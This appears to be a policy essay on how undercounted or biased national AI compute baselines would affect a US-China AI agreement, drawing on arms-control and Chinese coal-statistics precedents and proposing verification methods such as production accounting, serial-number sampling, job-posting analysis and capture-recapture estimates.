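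AI Frontiers recommends a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1 and describes the difficulties well. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If all the extra chips were 910Cs, the gap would be about 456,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a third of China's allowance in the example. With a yearly estimate, officials would also approve or block a whole year of orders based on the same faulty figure, and the chips would stay in use for years after anyone corrected it. AI Frontiers advises policymakers to choose the ratio based on which error they fear more.

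Some critics doubt that a ratio could work. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, the unit used in the Washington treaty, because a model's parameter count does not track its abilities. This is a strong objection to a ratio of models but a weaker one to a ratio of chips, because manufacturers publish their chips' speeds.

Even for chips, the choice of unit can change the recorded stock. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. Switching to the 16-bit definition would raise China's recorded stock in the clusters dataset by about 70 per cent but would not change a stock made up entirely of H100s.

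### Registration thresholds

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute depends least on existing databases. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each country would have to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared facility. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers.

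The registration threshold of 16 is low so that training a banned model on one unregistered group of chips would be very slow. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, but five years to perform 10²⁴. The clusters dataset has a threshold of about 2,000, so it would omit most of what the draft would require countries to register.

If every owner complied, the public undercount would not affect anyone's obligations, but it could still affect preparations. An inspectorate that planned its staffing from recorded hardware would have too few people in China, because it would expect five times as much work in the United States as in China when the true ratio in the example is 2.5 to 1.

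If the inspectorate could find only recorded hardware, the burden would fall on developers that publish. Alibaba would be easy to hold to the rules because it discloses its models' parameter and token counts. A Chinese company that trained a closed model for its own factories might escape the rules, as might a secretive American company, so publishing less would become an advantage.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement would fail first with hidden hardware. They judge that satellites reliably reveal sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 5,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent utilisation, could exceed the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in six days.

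They also point out that if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. A chip missing from the opening inventory could therefore stay outside the treaty for the rest of its working life.

Some thresholds move with the largest known training run, so they depend on a baseline. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. They expect a total of 103 to 306 models to exceed a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They describe their middle estimates as closer to lower bounds, because they used only Epoch AI's notable models.

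Under the moving rule, one secret run could leave the threshold too low for every developer. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule would cover models above 5 × 10²⁵. If another developer had secretly used 10²⁷, the threshold should be 10²⁶. Developers with models between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would have to register because a larger competitor had not disclosed its run.

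### Does the error run only one way?

The examples so far assume that databases miss more in China than in the United States, but the 2025 clusters data may well miss more in the United States. Epoch AI's newer customs-based estimates put the US share at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 in the clusters data. If the customs figures are right, the clusters data cover about 1.4 times as large a share of China's hardware as of America's. This comparison is rough because the two sources cover different periods.

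Ownership data suggest the same bias. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's ownership data, attribute to China 1.12 million of 20.2 million chips, or 5.5 per cent. The ratio of the American companies' share to China's is about 13 to 1, although American companies keep some of their chips abroad. The Chinese figure is close to the 1.2 million chips that China imported legally or made, which suggests it leaves out most smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 smuggled chips would lower the ratio to 8 to 1.

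The clusters dataset includes almost none of Google's own chips, which could explain part of the difference. A large public computing centre in China may have been easier to find than much of Google's computing capacity.

Counting planned sites could inflate the American figure. The clusters researchers left out 113 planned systems, which would have added 920,000 H100s to the 830,000 H100s and H200s they had confirmed as operating. Few of these systems are likely to be Chinese, since the United States bans the sale of H100s to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts planned capacity to 2030 but omits China for lack of information. A baseline that included announced plans would therefore count American sites that may never open but almost no planned Chinese sites.

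Possible duplicates can make a count too low or too high. The researchers excluded 92 systems that they thought had more than a 25 per cent chance of being listed twice. Excluding a system with a 30 per cent chance of being a duplicate is a mistake seven times in ten, but keeping every doubtful entry would have counted some machines twice.

Figures based on sales have a similar problem, because a sold chip may not be running yet. Assuming chips take three months to install, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. A country whose purchases are growing quickly has a larger share of its chips waiting to be installed, so a sales baseline would overstate its working capacity more than that of a country whose purchases are growing slowly.

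China's working capacity may also be lower than its chips' rated speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing in China, but notes that this is based on rated speed, which may not match real performance. A treaty that used rated speed would count a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip with the same rating as equal, even if the Huawei chip did less useful work.

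The highest estimate of China's computing, from ChinaTalk, is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. It is high partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad through the cloud. A second ChinaTalk article, which starts from demand, does not strongly confirm this figure. It also reaches 2.8 million, but only by taking a minimum estimate of about 558,000 and assuming that China uses just 20 per cent of its total capacity. At 40 per cent, the result would be 1.4 million.

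Databases of models can also err in both directions. They omit some Chinese models and lack compute figures for many leading American ones. Estimates from test scores tend to be too high for efficient or distilled models, so they could put a Chinese model above a threshold that its training never reached. Even a small error would be enough to do this for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is close to 10²⁵ FLOP.

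The clusters data probably overstate China's size relative to the United States, while Epoch AI's database of data centre sites, where at least three of the 99 sites are in China, understates it. A negotiator therefore can't correct these databases by adding a fixed percentage to China's total.

### Looking small or looking large

Some governments would try to influence their starting figures because those figures would affect their obligations. If inspection is weak, a government facing a cap gains by appearing to have fewer chips, since any chip missing from the inventory escapes the limit. It gains by appearing to have more chips if inspection is strong, because a higher declared stock means a higher cap.

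A state could understate its compute without telling an obvious lie. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state might let some of its chips "go missing" and send them to a secret data centre. This excuse is believable only if chips do sometimes go missing. If 1 per cent of China's roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents disappeared in an ordinary year, the government could explain away about 19,000 of them, enough for a site almost twice the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. The paper expects a chip census to reach high coverage fairly easily, because a few companies own most of the chips, but it adds that governments may be able to make companies falsify their records.

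A country facing a percentage cut gains by declaring chips it no longer needs. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. That rule is sensible for stopping owners from passing off working chips as scrap, but under a 20 per cent cut it would let a country fill its inventory with broken chips and then meet the cut by destroying those first.

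Before negotiators fix a ratio from current stocks, both sides would want to look large, because a higher starting figure secures a permanently larger share. Under an export rule like the House committee's, it is in China's interest to look small, because a smaller Chinese total allows more American sales to China.

A high estimate of Chinese production has also helped the case for selling China more chips. According to the committee's December letter, reports on the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China said that officials had considered forecasts of Huawei making "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Under the committee's own ratio, a high estimate would instead be a reason to sell fewer chips. The committee also complains in the letter that Huawei presents the 910C as a genuine rival to Nvidia's chips, but the Reuters article it cites is headlined with a statement by Huawei's chief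 executive that the United States exaggerates the company's achievements.

If a baseline undercounts a country's compute, that country can ask for a correction only by revealing what the database missed. For the United States, this would mean publishing figures that Google and Amazon prefer to keep private. For China, it could mean declaring several hundred thousand smuggled chips, which would expose the companies that bought them and help American prosecutors find the sellers. Beijing might prefer to accept a baseline it knew was too low.

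## How could an agreement correct a biased baseline?

Governments have corrected inaccurate baseline figures even when they had reasons not to. The Soviet Union did so in 1991 under pressure from the other parties to an arms treaty, and China revised its coal statistics upward in 2015. An AI agreement could copy methods from both cases, although some would work less well for chips.

### Soviet weapons, 1990 to 1991

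The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters that 22 states could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. When the states signed it on 19 November 1990, each declared its holdings, which helped determine how much it had to destroy. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks, about half of the 41,580 it had kept in the area in July 1988. American officials told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet figures for all weapons were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low.

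Most of the gap had a legal explanation. The Soviet army had moved thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, and the Soviet foreign minister had described the moves in a letter a month before the signing. By January 1991 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the gap to 2,000 or 3,000 items. In March the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the stockpile east of the Urals was "not illegal under the treaty" but a cause for concern (Hansard, 1991).

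The dispute over the reassigned weapons was harder to settle. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official American account, the Soviet Union left almost 5,500 items out of its total because they belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence, missile or civil defence units, which it said the treaty did not cover. The other 21 signatories disagreed, and Bush did not send the treaty to the Senate until the two sides had resolved it.

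In a separate, legally binding statement in Vienna on 14 June 1991, the Soviet Union promised to cap the weapons of its naval, coastal and missile units at their November 1990 levels. It also opened the naval and coastal units to challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit places outside the agreed list of sites. To make up for the weapons these units held, it promised to give up 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery on top of the cuts it was already required to make.

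The terms were generous to the Soviet Union, which could refit 753 of the armoured vehicles as a similar type that the treaty did not limit. It could also move about half of the other weapons east of the Urals if it destroyed the same number there in view of satellites. Neither side had to give up its reading of the treaty, and the statement's drafters chose a new phrase for the disputed weapons to avoid saying whether the treaty limited them. According to Hansard, Hogg told Parliament in July that the Soviet Union would now comply with the limits in practice.

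A settlement was possible largely because the Soviet Union had not hidden these weapons. Its declaration showed which units held them, so both sides were arguing about the same 933 tanks. The treaty also set up a joint group to handle disputes and gave states 90 days to correct their data. The other governments could also refuse to ratify it.

An AI agreement could copy the correction period and the joint group. But a dispute about smuggled chips would start without an agreed number, and relying on outside figures would be risky. The first American estimate of the Soviet discrepancy was about ten times too high. States could also repeat the Soviet moves by shipping chips to a country outside the agreement or assigning them to a military body it did not cover.

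### China's coal revision

In *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported that China had raised its figures for coal use between 2000 and 2013 by up to 14 per cent. China's statisticians gave no specific explanation. Zheng, Shan and colleagues, in *How modifications of China’s energy data affect carbon mitigation targets*, link the change to the 2013 national economic census. China holds this census every five years and uses it to check figures from local governments. The two previous censuses had also led to upward revisions.

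China had promised to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of economic output, from its 2005 level by 40 to 45 per cent by 2020 and by 60 to 65 per cent by 2030. Zheng and colleagues recalculated its progress with both sets of statistics, extending the older set to 2014 and assuming that recent trends would continue.

| | Old statistics | Revised statistics |
|---|---|---|
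| Carbon intensity in 2005 | 100 | 105 |
| Reduction achieved by 2014 | 29.9 per cent | 25.2 per cent |
| Year of a 40 per cent reduction | 2018 | 2020 |
| Year of a 60 per cent reduction | 2026 | 2028 |

The revision changed China's apparent progress because it raised the figures for later years by a larger percentage, about 12 per cent for 2014. The old statistics had missed a larger share of the coal in those years. Raising every year's figure by 5 per cent would have left the apparent progress unchanged. Chip databases can distort growth in the same way when their coverage changes.

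A limit on total energy use was more sensitive to the revision. *How China produced more coal than it thought in 2013* (2015), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, calculated that under China's fixed energy target for 2020, emissions could grow from 2013 by 2.5 per cent a year with the old statistics and 0.7 per cent with the new ones, or 1.2 per cent if the government raised the target to match the revision. A fixed cap on chips would be similarly sensitive, since every chip added to the count would use up some of the allowance.

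Observers disagreed about how much the revision mattered. Climate College, at the University of Melbourne, argued that it did not undermine China's international targets. Carbon Pulse, a news service on carbon markets, also thought the intensity targets were safe, but expected more pressure on Beijing to change them because they would now do less to limit total emissions. The projections by Zheng and colleagues fit both views, since China would still reach its 40 per cent reduction on time. The new figures therefore did China little harm, which probably made it easier to publish them.

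China also had a census to check the usual reports against, and it corrected the whole series back to 2000. Outsiders could then compare the base year and the latest year on the same terms. An AI agreement could require any state that corrects its chip count to revise its earlier figures too, so that better counting would not be mistaken for new construction.

### Confidential declarations

A government could declare its data centres, chips and large training runs to the other parties, or to an inspectorate, without publishing them. This confidentiality would reassure Google and Amazon more than the Chinese government, because the American government would still see the declarations. Before declaring anything, China might want a promise of immunity for people who smuggled chips.

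Even a false declaration can be useful. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that a state that must list every site has to tell a much more detailed lie, which one inspection may be enough to expose. Syria told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration.

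Public databases could expose a false declaration about a known site. If China left Huawei's Horinger campus off its list, anyone with a satellite image of it could object. But if China declared 40,000 H100-equivalents there, half of Epoch AI's estimate, the figure would still fall within the estimate's 90 per cent interval. A state could therefore understate many sites by half without public data contradicting it.

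Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. Baker found that the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries. It acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and it had special powers in Iraq after the Gulf War. Its older inspection system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker describes open-source information and satellite images as suggestive, and says inspectors usually need to visit a site to settle the matter.

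More recent proposals for AI give public data a similar supporting role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using news reports, social media and suppliers' documents to find suspicious sites, which inspectors could then visit. Scher and colleagues would combine open sources with mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence, and let the United States and China each verify compliance independently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating computing hardware and checking what it does as separate goals. The distinction matters for a baseline because checks on how chips are used work only for chips that inspectors already monitor, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out.

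For leads like these, a public database has one advantage over an intelligence report, which is that both governments can examine it. Epoch AI's clusters dataset has less of this advantage for China, because Epoch withheld its Chinese sources to protect them. Chinese officials could reasonably refuse to answer a claim they were not allowed to check.

### Matching production to installed chips

Inspectors could also compare a declaration with the number of chips that should exist:

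chips made + imports − exports − scrapped chips = installed chips + chips in storage or transit

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and allows four months for installation. If China declared 700,000 of them installed at the end of July, about 207,000 would be unexplained. Some might be in warehouses or abroad. But because the unexplained number is small compared with total sales, an error of up to 20 per cent in the sales estimate could put it anywhere from 26,000 to 388,000.

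Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar calculation for the whole world. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, though it had found the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that owners could be found for much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is a hundred times the size that satellites can reliably detect, so it rules out very little. It could also be too low, because a company that appears to own chips may have secretly passed them to a smuggler.

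Inspectors with access to factories could replace many of these estimates with records. Baker describes instruments on chip-making machines to count output, checks on the materials that factories buy, and monitors at the exits. At each data centre, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 5 per cent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Baker suggests making owners keep each chip for a minimum period, so that they couldn't claim to have just shipped the missing chips elsewhere.

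These checks work best for new chips. For chips sold before the agreement, inspectors would depend on old sales records, which do not show where smuggled chips went.

### Ranges and scheduled reviews

A treaty could set a provisional baseline and replace it as inspectors learned more. Adding Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips to China's legal stock gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and negotiators could choose the provisional figure from that range.

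Each side would still push for the end of the range that suited it. The treaty would also need a rule for chips found later. If every discovery raised a country's cap, the country would lose nothing by hiding chips. A fairer rule would set an opening period, like the 90 days for correcting Soviet data, in which newly declared chips raised the baseline. Chips that inspectors found afterwards would count against the cap without raising it. A government that expected good inspections would then do best to declare everything at the start.

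The treaty would need frequent reviews because, at the growth rate in IDC's figures, China's computing performance would rise 17-fold in the five years between two Chinese economic censuses. Yearly reviews would track that growth better, but each would give an unhappy government a chance to reopen the bargain or stall. Reviewing only the count, and not the permitted ratio or percentage, would reduce that risk.

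Baker's history of nuclear inspections supports starting with an incomplete system. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Baker recommends giving an early AI inspection system the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

### Joint datasets

A joint dataset would combine a Chinese institution's access with a method that foreigners could check. Zheng and colleagues published their emissions data on a free platform, China Emission Accounts and Datasets, with funding from Chinese and British public bodies. They used official energy statistics but took their emission factors (the carbon dioxide released per tonne of fuel) from surveys of Chinese coal mines. The earlier study that supplied these factors had found that international organisations overestimated China's 2013 emissions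 by up to 14 per cent. Local knowledge of the coal therefore lowered the emissions estimate, while the census raised the recorded amount of coal.

An obvious first project for AI would be to compare Epoch AI's list of Chinese models with the much longer one from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Matching the names would show how much of the difference comes from missing models and how much from repeated versions. A joint list of chips would be much harder to make, because the Chinese partner would probably need official permission to share it and could not easily publish a figure that embarrassed the government. The work by Zheng and colleagues had a milder form of the same weakness, since its fuel amounts all came from one official source.

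### Chinese-language records and job postings

Researchers can also collect more Chinese records without a partner. A tender for a public computing centre may give the type and number of chips. Environmental approvals may describe the cooling equipment and generators. Prospectuses have already disclosed how much MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research compute. The regulator's lists of filed services can lead researchers to companies they had not heard of.

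None of these sources covers the whole industry. Tenders come mainly from public bodies, whose machines the databases already cover best, and only companies that want outside shareholders publish prospectuses. Collecting more of both could leave the largest private companies as poorly recorded as before. Researchers would also have to save copies quickly, because Chinese websites have removed pages after foreign reports cited them. They would need to search American permits and filings as thoroughly as Chinese sources to avoid introducing a new bias.

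Job postings come directly from the private developers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. A company that wants suitable applicants has to describe the work, including the hardware.

One ByteDance job advertisement sought an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so the company evidently still ran models on Nvidia chips. Another favored applicants who had worked with Huawei's Ascend chips or Cambricon's. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues think Z.ai's largest models are 10 to 100 times bigger. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones.

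The postings also revealed that Moonshot was hiring people to buy cloud computing and combine it with its own sites, that MiniMax was building data centres, and that DeepSeek had a data centre job in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek's posting narrows a search of satellite images to one region, although a very large one.

Wu and colleagues could not tell from the postings how much compute any company had or how the company divided it between uses. They also found nothing about renting chips abroad, one of the largest unknowns in China's total compute. A posting describes what a company plans or hopes to do, and a company that knew foreign analysts were reading its postings could word them more vaguely.

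The study covered only six well-known developers, so it could not find unknown ones. Wu and colleagues note that Chinese companies outside the AI industry also train large models. The delivery company Meituan, for example, has built a model with 560 billion parameters. Searching across all employers for those hiring people to train large models might reveal others. This would be a big job but a feasible one, since *China's AI Workforce*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, used 6.8 million Chinese job postings to study demand for AI workers.

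### Estimating what two lists both miss

Researchers with two lists of Chinese models can estimate how many models are missing from both. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Say that list A has 60 models, list B has 50, and 30 are on both. List B has found half of the models on list A. If it has also found half of all the others, its 50 models are half of the total, which must be about 100. In general,

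estimated total = (models on A × models on B) ÷ models on both

The two lists contain 80 different models (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 are missing from both. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes the estimate uncertain by about 16 models in either direction.

The main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that a model on list A is no more likely than any other to be on list B. Lists that share sources break this assumption because they include the same well-publicised models, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

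| What happened | On A | On B | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| B's compilers copy 10 more models from A | 60 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 100 |
| B's compilers copy everything on A | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Neither search can find 50 closed models | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 150 |
| The analyst fails to match 5 models with two names | 60 | 50 | 25 | 120 | 100 |

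The 50 closed models are the most worrying case for China. If both searches depend on downloads, papers and leaderboards, the estimate covers only the kind of model that appears in those sources, even if the searches are careful and separate. That estimate looks exactly like the correct one in the first row.

Errors can also push the estimate up. Chinese companies often give a model different names in Chinese and English, and an analyst who misses a match will undercount the overlap between lists. Using specialised lists, such as one of research models and one of commercial products, also pushes the estimate up.

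Comparing Epoch AI's list with Stanford HAI's would be useless, because Stanford HAI takes its models from Epoch AI. The Chinese academy's list would be better for comparison if the academy published the names on it. The regulator's list might be better still, since companies file because the law requires it rather than to get attention, but someone would first have to work out which model each service runs on. Analysts should also make separate estimates for open and closed models and for each country, because a single total would hide the differences that bias a baseline.

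### Chinese views and Britain's proposal

China is not known to have published a position on letting foreigners inspect its AI data centres. President Xi stressed security and control in his July 2026 speech, which suggests little enthusiasm for giving foreign governments a list of chips.

In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in signing a statement at a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on AI risk. They called for research into private and secure ways to verify safety claims. States might later use these methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs. The signatories were not speaking for their governments.

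The coal research is a more practical example. Zheng and colleagues, who had Chinese state funding, wrote that local governments manipulated energy data for political benefit. They recommended more on-site surveys and suggested using satellites to verify emissions. Criticizing local statistics may be safer than criticizing national ones, but an AI agreement could draw on the same interest in accurate local data, because Beijing also needs to know what its provinces and companies have built.

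Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group, which includes China and the United States, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI that year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says developers would be open with governments and the public about risks, report incidents quickly, and let independent experts check how they manage those risks. The announcement does not mention chips, training compute or national totals, so a developer could apparently do all of this without disclosing the size of its training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and could propose compute reporting there.
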